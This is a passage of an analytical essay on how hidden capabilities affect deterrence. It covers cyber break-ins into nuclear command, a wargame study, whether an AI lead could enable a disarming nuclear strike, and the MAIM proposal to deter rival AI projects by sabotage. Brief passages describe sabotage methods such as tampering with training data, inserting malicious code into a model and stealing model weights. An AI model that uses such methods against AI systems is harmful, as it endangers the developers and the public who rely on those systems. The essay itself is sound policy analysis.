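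- **To substitute for force.** A much stronger state shows the weapon to a rival that underestimates it, and so avoids a more dangerous display of strength.
- **To reduce risk.** When the two sides are about equal, a defender shows the weapon to make a reckless challenger think again.
- **To compensate for setbacks.** A state that has fought badly elsewhere shows the weapon to restore its reputation. Jensen and colleagues expect this of Russia after its losses in Ukraine.

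All three depend on the rival noticing the weapon and believing that it works. Many of the study's examples, such as hypersonic missiles, remain useful after the rival knows about them, so its advice is less helpful for a clandestine capability. A crisis gives the rival less time to develop countermeasures, which favours revealing the capability then. But if the capability threatens the rival's nuclear forces, revealing it could also persuade the rival to use those forces while it still can.

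### Breaking into nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay think this problem is worst when one state breaks into another's nuclear command system, which includes the sensors, headquarters and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a launch. They are otherwise sceptical about cyberwar, which they think mainly supplements other kinds of power. They worry about this case because publicity affects cyber and nuclear weapons so differently.

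A state can show off its nuclear missiles without losing much military advantage, because even an enemy that knows all about them can't be sure of stopping every one. The Soviet Union, for example, drove missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers. This openness helps rivals agree about what a war would do to them, and so makes war less likely. Cyber operations, by contrast, depend on weaknesses that the target has not noticed. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to develop. It was discovered in 2010, and within weeks engineers had fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

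Suppose a state has secretly hacked its rival's nuclear command system. It knows it is stronger than it looks, while the rival still believes its own deterrent is intact. The first state could correct the rival's mistake only by disclosing the hack, and the rival would then repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

In the earlier brinkmanship example, one government, A, would lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange and would accept a risk of about 2 percent. Its rival, B, cares three times as much about the dispute and will accept about 6 percent, so A would normally give way at once. If A has secretly disabled most of B's missiles and expects to lose only 100 in an exchange, it will accept a risk of up to 18 percent. B still expects A to give up at 2 percent, so it holds on, and the risk of nuclear war climbs to 6 percent before B backs down. B might grow suspicious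 when A doesn't give way, but it could just as easily conclude that A is bluffing.

What happens next depends on whether the target notices. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish these outcomes in a crisis, including cases where the target believes in a break-in that never happened:

| | No break-in | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| Target thinks it has found a break-in but can't fix it | Rival can bluff, or target may strike early | Rival can coerce, or target may strike early |
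| Target thinks it has found and fixed a break-in | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Most earlier writers worried about the case in the middle row, where a frightened government might use its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that danger, but they think an undetected break-in is worse, because a government that doesn't know it has been weakened has no reason to compromise, as it might if it found out.

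They expect the greatest danger when a strong state faces a much weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is better at breaking in and has a better chance of destroying a small arsenal. The weak state is less likely to notice and may rely on nuclear threats to make up for its other weaknesses. Two equally capable powers are safer because each would find it harder to break in unseen.

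### How sure can the attacker be?

The argument holds only if the attacker trusts its secret means to work. But the effects of a break-in may not last, and a blinded enemy would eventually recover and expect an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the United States would have used CANOPY WING only together with strikes on Soviet nuclear forces. Such an attacker has to be confident in both the break-in and the strikes.

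Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the attacker's confidence depends largely on how the target has built its network. If everything passes through a few hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure that disabling one would do lasting damage, and has more reason to start a war deliberately. If the network has many small centres with several routes between them, the attacker can have little confidence in the effects of an attack. If the network also serves conventional forces, an attack meant to affect only a conventional war might damage nuclear command by mistake.

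This helps explain why scholars have disagreed about whether cyber operations make nuclear war more likely. Those who predict danger usually reason from nuclear theory. Those who are less worried point out that past cyber operations have rarely led to violence, but few of those operations threatened a nuclear arsenal. Nobody has yet tested Schneider's hypotheses on real nuclear networks, but they suggest that a government can discourage attackers by spreading out its network, even if it never finds every weakness. Such a network is more expensive and less efficient, and its complexity may cause accidents if it is also tied to conventional forces.

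The attacker's own leaders may not know what their side can do. Green and Long describe how the United States restricts its most sensitive programmes to small groups, so very few officials have the whole picture. In some classified wargames, players learn only that a secret capability exists and have to trust that it will work. One organiser called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A break-in cannot embolden the officials running a crisis if they have never heard of it, but it might embolden them too much if they have heard only that it works.

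### A wargame with 115 teams

Nobody has a large set of real attacks on nuclear command to study. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, therefore ran a wargame in which they could control who had a cyber weapon. They held it twelve times with 580 players, of whom 71 percent were American and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About one in six had expertise in nuclear matters, and a similar share in cyber operations. The game took about three hours and ran as follows:

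1. Teams of four to six played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. A neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in one of its regions, claimed the region and threatened to use nuclear weapons to keep it.
2. The organisers randomly assigned each team a cyber weapon, a weakness, both or neither. The weapon had a "high probability of success" and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A team with a weakness learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against it.
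3. Each team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and the players explained their reasoning in a survey.
4. The teams then planned for a second, more severe crisis, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

No team chose a nuclear attack in the first crisis, and 9 percent did in the second. All of these had the cyber weapon:

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear attack, second crisis |
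|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

Fear of losing control of their weapons did not lead vulnerable teams to strike preemptively, although many theorists had expected this to be the danger. No team cited a cyber weakness in its plan as a reason for nuclear use, and about 60 percent of players whose teams had only a weakness said in the first crisis that it made them more restrained. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

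The cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the second crisis, 43 plans described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these included a cyber attack on nuclear command. Nineteen plans combined the cyber attack with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence in a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of a weakness.

At most about ten teams chose a nuclear attack. If the weapon made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance that all ten would come from that half is about 1 in 1,000, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent amounts to only a few teams and could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in nuclear alerts during the first crisis.

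The evidence that players were overconfident is weaker than the evidence that they were bold. The organisers had told them that the weapon would probably work, so relying on it was not obviously a mistake. A better sign of overconfidence is that about 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included a cyber attack on nuclear command in their second plan, even though nobody had told them they could carry one out.

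Some vulnerable teams authorised lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or proposed automating the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. In the first crisis, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked its command system. In the second crisis, most teams with the cyber weapon chose that kind of attack, often because they thought it less likely to escalate than an air strike. If such teams had faced each other, an attack that one side considered cautious could have started a nuclear war.

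### What players can tell us about leaders

The game's main strength is that it allows comparison between teams that faced the same crises. Chance decided which teams had the cyber weapon, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the weapon. The plans and surveys also record the reasons for each choice, which governments usually keep secret. Games can also be absorbing, and Thomas Schelling recalled that players in government wargames came to treat the situation as if it could be real.

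The percentages don't predict what a real cabinet would do. The players had no cities to lose and no voters or generals to answer to, and most had never held high office. They may have been readier than a president to try an interesting weapon, or more anxious not to look reckless in front of colleagues. Real leaders can also question the people who built a cyber weapon, and might find it far less dependable than the one in the game. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the game's weapon very powerful, and say that a real one like it is unlikely unless the target has a highly centralised command system.

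The teams also had no opponent. Each wrote one plan per crisis, and nothing it did in the first crisis affected the second. The game therefore shows how a secret advantage changes one side's plans, but not the collision that Gartzke and Lindsay fear. The vulnerable teams all knew they were vulnerable, and their restraint supports the view that a government that discovers a break-in may become more careful. To test the more dangerous case, organisers would have to set a team with the cyber weapon against one that wrongly believed its command system was secure, and let both keep raising the risk until one backed down.

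## Could a hidden lead in AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

The cyber weapon in the wargame could only stop a neighbour from launching its missiles for a while. A state with a large lead in AI might gain several advantages at once, such as the ability to find submarines, follow missile trucks, break into command networks and shoot down any missiles the enemy still managed to launch. Each of these would lower q in the attacker's test, perhaps without the target knowing.

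Nobody has publicly shown that AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, so the evidence consists of forecasts. Generous, Cook and Pruet, researchers connected with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, looked for early signs. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this gave them little reassurance because a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. A simple calculation supports their caution. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough, and a 90 percent chance that it would hide one. After hearing nothing, the analyst should still put the chance of a breakthrough at about 9 percent.

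### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They made their case in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. An attacker could take away a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all its weapons, by cutting the links that carry launch orders, or by building defences that stop the surviving missiles. AI could help with each task, but each has obstacles that AI may not remove:

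| | How AI might help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Combining faint signals from many sensors | Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound; the target can use decoys and jamming |
| Finding mobile missiles | Sorting through images faster than human analysts | Netting, decoys and frequent moves |
| Disabling command networks | Discovering weaknesses in software | Backup systems, deep bunkers and orders prepared in advance |
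| Stopping missiles in flight | Telling warheads from decoys | Decoys are cheaper than interceptors |

Many of these countermeasures are simple, so a country could use them without matching its rival's AI. Even destroying a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

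The attacker would have to destroy the submarines, mobile missiles and silos at almost the same moment. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of success against each, its chance of succeeding against all three would be only 86 percent. At 99 percent each, it would still have a 3 percent chance of failing, and a single missed submarine might carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker also couldn't check whether its true chances were 99 percent or 80 percent, because a full rehearsal would look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake everything on an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese weapon.

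The physical obstacles and the backup systems are well established. However, Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that the target will notice the danger and respond in time. They acknowledge that the Soviet navy was slow to respond when American forces learned to track its submarines, though this never brought the United States close to a disarming strike. Some responses also take much longer than putting up netting. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's new *Columbia*-class missile submarines will have taken 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

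Near-certainty may also be too strict a standard. Many scholars think a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. If that is right, AI could make a government willing to take more risks in a crisis, as in the earlier hacking example, even if it still could not carry out a disarming strike.

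### How a large lead might end deterrence

The strongest case on the other side comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive to prepare. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he compares what each side must spend to cancel out the other's latest purchase. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would win. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

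Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration, mostly for work that AI might take over. If both costs fell to zero, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they do now, a two- or threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut their remaining production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that components are also expensive because suppliers have to recover their design and testing costs. This makes large savings plausible, but the tenfold figure is harder to accept because much of the remaining cost is for materials and physical work, and he says his forecast needs no progress in robotics.

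Pimpale's longer paper, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country could be ready to disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The estimate is a judgement, and he does not say how large a lead would be sufficient. The scenario assumes that:

- AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace until some time between 2032 and 2038.
- AI can by then do most programming and routine office work, though it need not be superintelligent.
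- Either the United States or China is well ahead of the other, and both have brought AI into their armed forces and defence industries.

The lead is the most doubtful of these. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months. A rival seven months behind would have equally good AI long before the leader finished a two-year building programme, so the lead would have to grow a great deal. He thinks it might, because better AI speeds up the development of its successors and governments may stop secrets from leaking between companies. However, he is very unsure which country would end up ahead.

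Pimpale and the two sceptics also disagree about missile defence. He thinks a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit once AI had made them cheap. Winter-Levy cites a possible price of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. They differ largely because they expect AI to affect costs differently, and nobody yet has data from a defence programme that AI has transformed.

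### What could be kept secret

A country that was gaining such an advantage could build it openly or in secret. Pimpale sees a trade-off much like the one Green and Long describe for clandestine capabilities:

| | Advantage for the leader | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open build-up | The rival may give in without a war, and spies have less to expose | The rival works on countermeasures |
| Secret build-up | The rival has less reason to prepare | A single leak could ruin the plan, and the leader gains only by actually fighting a nuclear war |

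Some of these capabilities are easier to hide than others. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or sensors spread across an ocean, but they might miss a sudden improvement in how a country analyses the intelligence it already collects, which Winter-Levy considers the most likely source of a dangerous surprise. Better analysis could help find weapons but could not stop the ones it missed, and Pimpale himself says the whole scheme depends on missile defence. An AI lead in analysis alone is therefore probably not enough for a disarming strike, and the missile defence that might make it enough is hard to hide. A government could try to pass off military satellites as civilian ones, but it would have to keep up an enormous deception for several years.

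Secrecy would also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Pimpale thinks a treaty would probably be the lagging country's best option, even on bad terms. But neither side would want to reveal its clandestine capabilities, so they would disagree about q. They would also be unsure of each other's resolve. The lagging country could not tell whether the leader would strike, and the leader could not tell whether its rival would launch on the first warning or surrender. Pimpale suggests using AI negotiators whose memories could be erased after each session, but doubts governments would trust them enough to rely on them alone.

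### Why belief may matter more than fact

A government can start worrying about a rival's AI breakthrough without proof of one. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that similar evidence is unlikely when a rival crosses a critical threshold in AI. A country accused of having a secret breakthrough would struggle to prove that it had none, much as Iraq struggled to prove that its weapons were gone.

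Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security and some economists for *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper, and found that none was confident about predicting the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that "the problem is massive uncertainty" and that decision-makers hear both that AI will end humanity and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

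Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate the problem. Suppose that by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and they also quote researchers who think AI could slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. But governments order submarines to last most of a century, so they cannot easily wait to find out how AI will affect the pace of science.

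This uncertainty can make governments complacent or alarmed. Pruet and colleagues warn of "false stability", in which governments put off expensive precautions because nobody can show they are needed. They also argue that a state is less likely to act rashly if it believes AI will improve gradually and leave it time to respond. If it expects a sudden jump that gives its rival a decisive advantage, it has more reason to act first, perhaps by attacking the rival's AI project. The paper is useful evidence of what confuses American officials, but less so of what AI can do. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject, and Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so the two papers are not independent.

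Alarmed governments could protect their weapons by dispersing them, keeping them on higher alert or letting more people order a launch. Pimpale expects some of these changes long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) adds that states might build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. North Korea said in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. These measures make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

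A government that wrongly suspects its rival of having a hidden lead could make accidental nuclear war more likely. In a hypothetical example, a government sees a 5 percent chance that its rival has a secret means of disarming it, and a 10 percent chance each year that a rival with such a means would use it, so it estimates the yearly risk of a disarming attack at 0.5 percent. Delegating launch authority would remove this risk but add a 0.2 percent yearly risk of accidental nuclear war. If the government considers the two disasters equally bad, it delegates. If the rival never had the secret means, the government has gained nothing and has accepted a 4 percent risk of accidental war over 20 years. If the rival delegates for the same reason, the combined risk is nearly 8 percent.

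*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, likewise attributes the risks that states take when they bring AI into nuclear forces to beliefs about technological progress as well as to progress itself. But uncertainty can also prevent war. Rehman notes that AI will help states hide and deceive as well as search, so a government may never be sure how far ahead it is. That should make it more reluctant to strike first. If doubt restrains potential attackers but pushes potential targets towards riskier precautions, the main danger from hidden progress in AI may be an accident rather than a deliberate attempt to disarm a rival.

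### A race between detection and evasion

AI could also help a state hide a new nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog (2025) model this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* with an index equal to evasion capability minus detection capability. The index starts at −30 (20 for evasion and 50 for detection) because most experts think inspectors and intelligence agencies are currently ahead. At zero, a secret programme has roughly an even chance of escaping detection.

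Evasion improves along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. AI, 3D printing and design software drive it, and companies have commercial reasons to keep improving all three. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after shocks such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the ordinary case it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. A crash programme would instead add 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and make detection more precise. The table shows the results for three rates of early growth in evasion:

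| Doubling time for evasion | When evasion overtakes ordinary detection | Chance of an undetected programme within ten years | Same, with a crash detection programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | After 6.3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | After 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | After 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

(The overtaking dates in the last two rows follow from Allison and Herzog's formulas.) Nearly all the risk comes from the years after evasion overtakes detection, so early upgrades to detection help a lot. When evasion is improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. At the fastest rate of improvement, even the crash programme delays the overtaking date by only a few months. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would do better to restrict the technology or give states less reason to want a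 bomb.

The table assumes that states attempt a secret programme once every 20 years on average. If more states tried because evasion had a large advantage, the chance of an undetected programme in the fastest case would rise to 76 percent, or 59 percent with the crash programme.

Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to reasoning, not a prediction, and its units have no real-world meaning. They justify their rate of attempts partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. Their formula also allows only one chance to detect each attempt, although a real programme takes years and might be discovered later. The percentages are therefore much less reliable than the general point that detection has to improve before it falls behind.

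Allison and Herzog mostly expect AI to help those who hide, while Pimpale expects it to help those who search. Both could be right, because Pimpale's searcher is a superpower with the best AI and a huge budget, while Allison and Herzog's inspectors work for slow-moving institutions. A rise in the index could also lead to more preventive attacks, as weaker intelligence does in Jelnov and colleagues' model.

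### Limited wars with the arsenals intact

An AI lead could make conventional war more likely without threatening anyone's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib argue, much as Snyder did, that the lead would help most in proxy wars, where nuclear threats are rarely credible. If China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), they think the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In the attacker's test, the lead would raise G in disputes where s was already close to zero, and q would hardly matter.

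A lead in AI would still have limits. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet cannot force it to give way on what it cares about most. But if AI gave a country a *hidden* conventional advantage, its rival might refuse to compromise, as Russia did with Japan in 1904. This could lead to war even if the advantage were far smaller than a disarming strike would require.

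## Deterring a rival state's AI project when its progress is hidden

A government that fears a rival's progress in AI could attack the rival's project instead of waiting to see what it produces. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The threat can work only if governments can tell roughly how far their rivals have got, but progress in AI is much harder to see than a missile launch.

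### The case for MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might develop weapons that could overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. If that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its rivals. Other governments would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong.

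They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

Hendrycks and colleagues list the steps a worried rival might take, from the mildest to the most severe:

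1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing, for example by hacking its developers' phones.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the training data or the model, or hackers quietly make the training go wrong.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attack on data centres.** They think this would probably be unnecessary.
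5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state could do little to protect its AI project. Missiles could destroy any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could push spending to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. The paper concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the "default regime", because any state that tried to monopolise superintelligence would have to expect a rival to disable its project.

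They also want governments to deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. The AI equivalent would be an understanding not to fortify data centres.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which both sides had a second-strike capability. The two arrangements differ in most of the details:

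| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress in AI |
| What a government must detect | Missiles or explosions | What software is doing inside a building |
| When it must act | After the attack, if need be | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys cities and forces | Disables the project |
| What keeps the threat alive | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that stay open to sabotage |

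MAIM deters mainly by denial, whereas nuclear retaliation deters by punishment. A state whose race for superintelligence is sabotaged loses little except the project. In an early critique from RAND, an American research organisation, Iskander Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and the project costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 percent. If sabotage also brought a punishment worth 50, any chance above 60 percent would deter. This suggests that when the prize is large, a threat to disable the project deters only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed.

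*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that critics of MAIM have taken the nuclear analogy too literally. It argues that MAIM relies on acting first, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear programme, and does not require a retaliatory force that can survive an attack. It also argues that the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, and that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because protecting a project uses up resources and slows it down.

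This answers some of the criticism well, but it makes attacks on nuclear programmes the relevant precedent, and they are less encouraging than the Cold War. Iran's enemies threatened its programme for years, but Iran kept working on it and they eventually attacked. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas both leading AI powers do.

### Striking a harmless project or missing a dangerous one

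In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could easily overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turned out to be a national cloud computing service. Or it might fail to notice that Chinese researchers had found a much better design for AI models, and act too late.

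Chips, data centres and power stations are the easiest things to watch. Arnold worries mainly that progress may come from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data, which do not show up in satellite photographs. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spent on comparable systems. Senior American officials said it surprised them.

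Better algorithms make both mistakes more likely. A dangerous project can be smaller, so it is easier to miss. A large data centre also reveals less about what its owner is doing, so harmless sites attract more suspicion. An invented example shows the combined effect. Suppose a government is watching 100 foreign AI projects, of which ten are dangerous:

| | Progress depends mainly on hardware | Progress depends mainly on algorithms |
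|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous projects that raise the alarm | 90% | 60% |
| Share of harmless projects that raise the alarm | 10% | 30% |
| Dangerous projects missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless projects under suspicion | 9 | 27 |
| Chance that a suspected project is dangerous | 50% | 18% |

The government could reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before it acts, but it would then miss more dangerous projects. It would need better information to reduce both errors.

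Better algorithms can also make a fixed limit on hardware obsolete. If they cut the number of chips needed for a particular system by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in three years. An inspector still looking for sites with 100,000 chips would then miss it.

Arnold raises three further difficulties. A breakthrough might come too fast for a government to detect and respond to. Research is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. The spying that would reassure one state could also help it steal its rival's work, so the rival has reason to resist the spying or to spread false information that makes its own AI look weaker than it is.

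Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this would be true in any race for superintelligence. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice and disrupt it. They also point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily. A state with a better algorithm would presumably want to run it on as many chips as it could get, so watching hardware should remain useful even if it is not enough on its own.

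Their reply about races in general is only partly convincing. Governments might well misjudge one another's progress without MAIM, but under the proposal they would also prepare attacks and announce in advance that they will act on such judgements. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the earlier RAND critique, warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks each side would study the other with an intensity close to paranoia.

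### Where to draw the line

AI improves in small steps that are less obvious than a nuclear explosion. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this to slicing a salami, because a state could keep enlarging its training projects without ever taking a step big enough to provoke an attack. Challengers in limited wars use the same tactic.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They say sabotage is clearly justified at that point. They also argue that a threat can be vague and still deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down its power grid. Mild sabotage can serve as a warning when words are not clear enough.

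The proposed line would be much harder to identify from outside a laboratory than it is to define in theory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of the feedback loop may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. A foreign spy would have to work out how much the remaining human researchers contribute, which even the company may find hard to measure. The power grid example is also weak evidence, since rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid.

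A vague threshold is also harder to stay below in AI than in nuclear deterrence. A state unsure what would provoke nuclear retaliation can stay well below the threshold by not attacking, but a state unsure which kind of AI research will provoke sabotage would have to give up work with great commercial and scientific value. Even then, its rival might suspect it of continuing in secret.

### Would sabotage work?

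Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM attacks would succeed reliably enough to deter. The owner could rebuild a ruined data centre or move the training elsewhere, and it might learn to train one model across many sites. Mazarr also argues that, without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

However, the defenders need only delay the project, and present-day AI has weak points that are fewer in number than its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes another method in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. China might insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the American armed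 forces might then be afraid to use it. China could thus keep a superior model from giving the United States a military advantage without destroying anything.

Even when covert sabotage does damage, it has a weakness as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable, so an attacker could pass sabotage off as an ordinary failure. But a developer that blames a failed run on a software bug will not learn that a rival is willing to stop it. If the rival explains what it did, it reveals a clandestine capability. Green and Long describe this trade-off, which affects MAIM more than nuclear deterrence because cyberattacks are the preferred weapons under MAIM.

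Theft might also make sabotage unnecessary. An AI model is a set of files, which a rival could copy and run if it had enough chips. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model could count as a MAIM attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would destroy nothing, but it would give the thief a more dangerous system.

### Would a nuclear arsenal protect a data centre?

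Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on American data centres would be a limited attack on a nuclear-armed state. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that China might take the risk if American superintelligence threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, because waiting could then look as dangerous as fighting. China might also expect the United States not to answer a cyberattack or a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, since that would invite nuclear retaliation. Having these milder options could make China more likely to attack.

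In the attacker's test, q is close to 1, because everyone knows that the United States has weapons that would survive. The main doubts concern the American response and the AI project. Let u again be the chance that there is something worth destroying, e the chance that the attack would stop it, and V the loss the attacker would avoid by stopping it. The expected gain is then u × e × V, and the attack is worthwhile if

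u × e × V > s × L

As before, s is the chance of a nuclear reply and L, the loss it would cause, is 1,000. With invented values for two kinds of attack, the table shows how sure the attacker would have to be that the project is dangerous:

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of a nuclear reply | Certainty needed if V = 200 | Certainty needed if V = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1% |
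| Missile strikes | 80% | 20% | Not worthwhile even at 100% | 50% |

The arsenal offers almost no protection against covert sabotage, so even slight suspicion can provoke it. The arsenal protects well against missiles, unless the attacker is fairly sure its intelligence is correct and thinks losing the race would be about half as bad as nuclear war. The example leaves out conventional retaliation, which would make both attacks less attractive.

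Ukraine's strikes on Russian bomber bases and Iran's missile fire towards Dimona show that states will sometimes attack valuable sites in nuclear-armed countries. But both attackers were much weaker than the countries they attacked and already at war with them. A Chinese missile strike on the American mainland would look far more threatening. Delaney notes that the United States could not tell whether the missiles China could use at that range carried conventional warheads. American leaders might have to decide how to respond before any missiles landed.

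Even a cyberattack carries some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by fortifying its projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation, though they admit that this is risky. By the logic of the table, this strategy would work against a rival with modest fears but could provoke one that believed its survival was at stake, because hiding progress gives the rival more reason to assume the worst.

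### How likely is a preventive attack?

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives his own odds for each, using China as the attacker:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70 percent.
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months: 60 percent.
- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

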